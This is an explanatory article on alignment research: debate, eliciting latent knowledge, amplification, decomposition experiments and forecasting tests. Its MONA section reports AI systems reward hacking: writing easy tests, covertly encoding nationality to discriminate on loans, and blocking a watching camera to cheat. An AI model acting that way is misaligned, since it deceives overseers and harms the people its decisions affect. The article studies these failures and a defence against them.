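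In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate to deal with this, called *prover-estimator debate*. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover can then argue that one of these estimates is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. So the estimator no longer has to find the bad step. In the example it could give each step 99 percent and the conclusion 37 percent. To win, the prover would have to show which estimate was wrong, and it can't do that if it doesn't know where the error is either.

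They proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. The judge must be able to settle the simplest claims correctly, and the correct answer must have a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because raising each step from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the whole from 37 to about 90 percent. A case for a rail line that rests on several separate reasons might be stable, but a long chain of forecasts, each depending on the one before, probably wouldn't be.

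### Knowledge that comes only from data

In an interview with Filan published on December 2, 2021, Christiano gave a simple example of what decomposition leaves out. Nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by breaking the question into simpler ones, so someone has to look it up or measure it. A model learns many such facts in training, along with patterns that nobody has written down. Barnes had already seen the same difficulty in debate. If a model defends a rule of thumb by claiming that the rule worked throughout training, the judge may have to go through all the training data to check.

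In principle, a huge team of people could read the data and draw their own conclusions. Iterated amplification requires more than this, because copies of the AI must be able to answer each subquestion. A model may have learned a fact, such as the height of a tower, without having learned how to work it out.

As a remedy, Christiano suggested combining decomposition with a reference manual written by machine learning. People would trust the manual and use it to predict things such as the next word on a web page. Developers would score the predictions and adjust the manual until people who used it predicted well. Those people could then split up harder questions, taking facts like the height of the tower from the manual.

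A written manual can't hold everything that a neural network can. Christiano considered a network whose billion numbers describe how atoms move. A text containing all those numbers would be much harder to search for than the network itself. A person who had the text still couldn't do much with it, because they could use it to locate atoms but not people. Skills are also hard to put into words. An image model may have learned that a certain curve usually belongs to a book, but a written account of every such pattern would be enormous.

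The example of the atoms also shows what can go wrong when an AI doesn't represent the world in human terms. If someone asks it for a future in which people are happy, it may find one in which people *look* happy on camera. Christiano had spent much of that year looking for training methods that would translate between the AI's representation and a human's without just teaching the AI to predict what a person would say.

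Later in December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a report on this problem, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could tamper with the camera so that it still showed the diamond after the diamond was gone, and the AI might know this when the people watching didn't. One possible solution was to have AI help people, through methods such as amplification, understand the vault well enough to recognize the trick themselves.

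Their counterexample was that training may find useful knowledge more efficiently than science does. The AI could then contain knowledge that people and their AI assistants couldn't discover together with comparable resources. A model that output whatever the whole team would believe could still pass every check, as BAD does with a single overseer. Better assistance would make it harder for such a model to keep passing, but wouldn't rule it out.

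This counterexample shows that the method can fail, but it doesn't establish how often it would. Christiano told Filan that he deliberately worked on simple cases that might be very unrealistic, because he wanted an algorithm that would work in all of them. He also thought AI might transform the world before it regularly did things that people couldn't evaluate. Amplification could therefore be useful for years before it reached this limit.

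### Christiano's later view of amplification

In his question session in the spring of 2021, Christiano counted "getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" among the work he was proudest of, and as one of the steps that led to his new research. He saw about a 50 percent chance of finding an algorithm that looked on paper as if it should align powerful AI, and thought this made him more hopeful than most people around him. He expected that if AI suddenly became dangerous, developers would train it on the best human evaluations they could get, and that past discussion of debate and amplification would help them moderately.

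One questioner worried that the people in the tree would have goals of their own. A copy with vast resources might think it could do more good by sending some other message than by answering the question, and might even deceive the person asking. Christiano mostly didn't see this as a major issue, because in practice a supervised process involving contractors and researchers would fill the human's role, and each person would make few important value judgments. He was more concerned that an AI's highly optimized answers could lead those people to behave badly, whatever their motives.

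In the December 2021 interview, Christiano still wanted AI to help people evaluate AI, with each improvement letting them judge harder questions. By then he usually imagined combining this with a search for knowledge like the reference manual, because decomposition alone would miss what a model had learned from data. The interview is the latest of these statements to deal directly with amplification, and it dates from a time when the best AI systems were much weaker than today's.

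A year later, in December 2022, he discussed alignment with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Alfour expected AI systems to change abruptly when they moved from the laboratory into the world, so safety methods developed there might stop working. Christiano didn't think it was so hard to get useful feedback on alignment methods. He thought researchers could almost certainly study *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend, before it became dangerous.

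## What experiments since 2018 have tested

A direct test of Christiano's proposal would compare two ways of answering a question about the future. One forecaster, a person or an AI, would split the question into parts and combine the answers into a forecast, while another with the same resources would answer it without splitting it. The researchers would then wait to see which forecast was more accurate. The 2018 experiment wasn't a direct test, because a program split the puzzles and the researchers already knew the answers. Later experiments have come closer, some by testing decomposition on real texts and others by testing forecasts.

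### People who saw only part of the problem

The research organization Ought studied whether people could do the kind of work that iterated amplification requires. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses its title as the name for methods like HCH, in which many people each do a small, mostly independent piece of the work without knowing the big picture.

In one experiment, people solved programming puzzles as a relay, with each person working for about ten minutes and leaving notes for the next. One participant got furthest when the notes ended with a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Other notes ran to ten pages and took the whole ten minutes to read. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a similar experiment with mathematics, in which groups also struggled. That experiment showed little about decomposition in general, because the choice of problems, the teams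 or the software could each have caused the difficulty.

Ought (2020) then ran a more controlled experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a whole movie review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they thought was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with quotations from the review, or with smaller claims backed by their own quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted the original claim only if every step passed.

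| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with smaller claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Ought chose the passing mark for each row after seeing the data. Under three other settings, accuracy ranged from 55 to 67 percent. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

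The judges in the first row had no evidence, so their score measures guessing rather than undivided judgment. Reading a movie review takes a few minutes, and Ought treated the answer of the expert who had read it as correct. Splitting the argument could therefore at best match undivided judgment in this experiment.

Judges made some of the mistakes because they saw only parts of the text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. Other remarks in the review showed that they were older, including one that mentioned a college graduate, but the second expert couldn't fit this scattered evidence into a short quotation. Under one setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases judges had failed to notice that some key evidence was missing, which a quotation can't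 easily show.

### Summarizing whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, used decomposition in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) to train a model on a task that people rarely have time to check. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 summarized each passage. The model then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until a single summary covered the whole book. People trained it by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two it produced.

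A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, in total over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. Breaking the work into parts therefore let people supply far more training data than they could have by reading whole books, much as Christiano had hoped.

To test the model, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 more than 5 percent of the time and a 5 more than 15 percent. A few were as good as human summaries, but on average they were significantly worse, and they often read like lists of events.

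Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries of the parts because errors accumulated from one level of summaries to the next. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". People judging the next level compared each new summary with the summaries it was based on, not with the book, so they could not have known the marriage proposal was wrong if it had reached them.

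Information can also be lost when no summary is wrong. A novel may show resentment growing through dozens of details that are each too minor for a chapter summary but together form one of its main themes. A review of a transit plan could have the same problem if each of 50 neighborhoods lost a little access to hospitals and no copy reported the loss because it was so small.

Wu and colleagues didn't train a model to summarize books without splitting them, which they thought would probably have been infeasible with simple methods. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Their model, which did split books, beat earlier systems on a standard collection of book summaries, but those systems differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition. The people who rated the summaries knew the whole book, but nobody can rate a 40-year transit plan knowing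 its full results while an AI is still in training.

### Rewarding an action for its predicted value

In 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the other main part of Christiano's proposal, a reward based on a forecast. Their paper, *MONA*, described a method called "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

Ordinary training by reward gives an action credit for what happens afterwards. At step *i*, it pushes the AI to increase

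*r<sub>i</sub>* + *γr*<sub>*i*+1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>*i*+2</sub> + …,

where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ* sets how much later rewards count. This teaches an AI to plan ahead, but it also teaches the AI to prepare tricks that pay off later. For example, an AI that sets the targets for a bus line before designing it could choose targets that any design would meet.

MONA removes the later terms and puts a forecast in their place:

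1. The AI takes an action.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The developers add this prediction to any immediate reward.
4. Training adjusts the action using that total alone. Rewards from later steps never flow back to it.

The AI can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to help. Setting easy targets for the bus line would earn nothing extra unless the overseer thought easy targets were a good idea.

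Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three simple environments:

| Environment | Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write tests, then a program that passes them | Easy tests and poor programs | Programs that did better on hidden tests |
| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it | Rewrites that secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions that ignored nationality |
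| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | The AI blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | The AI pushed in one box |

The loan data rewarded discrimination because the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while whether their income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the AI described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, then based its decision on the tone of that description. A program that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. An AI trained with MONA scored about as high as possible without using nationality.

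*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final rates for Camera Dropbox from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. After ordinary training, the AI cheated 91.5 percent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, it never cheated, and it did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time.

In the programming and loan environments, both methods used the same rewards, so the difference in results came from whether training credited earlier actions with later rewards. This is good evidence that forecasts can replace outcomes in training without the overseer having to recognize every trick. But the two tasks had only two steps each, and nobody had to forecast anything difficult. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated the forecasts from an AI that already behaved as they wanted. They also proved that with perfect forecasts MONA would find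 the best possible behavior. But the MONA experiments didn't split any questions into parts, so they didn't test whether decomposition can produce good forecasts.

### What MONA gives up

MONA can't reward a good action whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues' example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant, but an overseer would probably have scored it badly. An overseer could also score the unexplained traffic-signal change discussed earlier badly. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and fix.

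MONA also doesn't stop an AI from deceiving the overseer with a single action. In the programming task, for example, an AI could write a program that looks up the expected answers to the tests. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. If the overseer approved an entire transit plan at once, the AI would have many ways to hide tricks in it.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the overseer's approval on results. They had an unchanging copy of the model finish the loan task, and rewarded the first step according to the copy's decision. The AI soon learned again to hide the nationality in its rewrite. This suggests that letting an overseer watch an action's early effects, as Christiano had proposed, could allow some of the tricks that a pure forecast prevents, although an overseer learns less from a month of passenger counts than from a finished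 task.

Getting help with the forecast carries a related risk. If an overseer asked a prediction market how well a loan application would turn out, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without saying why. The overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it. Copies of the AI could cause the same problem if they told the overseer how well an action would score but not why.

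Heath made a first attempt to replace the perfect forecasts in Camera Dropbox with a model's learned forecasts. In the best run, the AI still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. That low figure may mostly reflect too little training, since the run had 1,536 training steps and the original experiment had about a million. Heath's overseer also learned from examples of both cheating and intended behavior, but there would be no examples of cheating for a trick that nobody had discovered.

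### Splitting questions about real events

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) came much closer to the test described at the start of this section. They used AI to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether US regulators would approve a certain eye drug by the end of the year. They then compared forecasts made with and without decomposition on 500 of these questions.

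For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions whose answers would be informative. GPT-5 researched them and estimated the probability of each. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast using these results and GPT-5's research on the original question. For comparison, it also made a forecast using only the research on the original question. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt for a stricter decomposition, in which a model lists parts that together determine the answer. For a question about bankruptcy, those parts include the company's revenue and whether the wider market is favorable.

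Bosse and colleagues scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster would score 0. Since about 29 percent of the events happened, someone who always said 29 percent would score about 0.21. The forecasts scored 0.132 with decomposition and 0.141 without it. In repeated random samples of the results, the forecasts with decomposition scored better 94.4 percent of the time.

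That is encouraging, but the forecasts with decomposition had two other advantages. They drew on more research, and GPT-5 did that research two days later, when more news was available. Bosse and colleagues were testing whether more effort would improve the forecasts, so they didn't need to hold effort constant. Isolating the benefit of decomposition would require giving the undivided forecast the same extra research and the same two extra days.

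The improvement was also limited to calibration, according to the researchers' breakdown. Forecasts are well calibrated when, for example, events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. The forecasts with decomposition were slightly worse at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Across the full set of questions, the models had tended to overestimate how likely events were, so lowering every forecast a little might have achieved much of the same gain.

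All the forecasts were about whether an event would happen within about ten weeks. That was long enough for the researchers to see that large institutions almost never carried out a plan within three months of announcing it. Forecasters can use such a pattern to correct their next predictions, but they can't correct forecasts for the 2060s this way. Bosse and colleagues also didn't use the forecasts to train another AI, which might have learned to propose plans that exploited the forecasters' mistakes.

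### Judging research before its value is known

Copies of an AI that help an overseer will often have to judge work whose value shows only later. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this ability in *TASTE* by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Nineteen times out of 20, random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

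In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. METR had measured rapid progress on longer tasks, but this kind of judgment evidently hadn't improved to match. An overseer would have little reason to trust the combined opinion of several such models on a research plan.

But the experts' labels are also forecasts. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that people's judgments of research ideas often flip once someone has carried the ideas out. A model might therefore sometimes have been right when it disagreed with the experts, and even perfect agreement might only show that it had learned to make the same mistakes.

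*The Tasteful Agent* introduces a separate test, TASTE-BENCH, that uses outcomes instead. A model sees a point in a completed AI task where the agent could have gone in different directions, and must choose a direction without seeing what happened next. The recorded result determines which choice was better. Training a model on such judgments also improved its success at the tasks. This works because the tasks have already finished. If it takes ten years to find out whether a safety proposal works, developers who want to train an AI on it now have only the experts' opinions.
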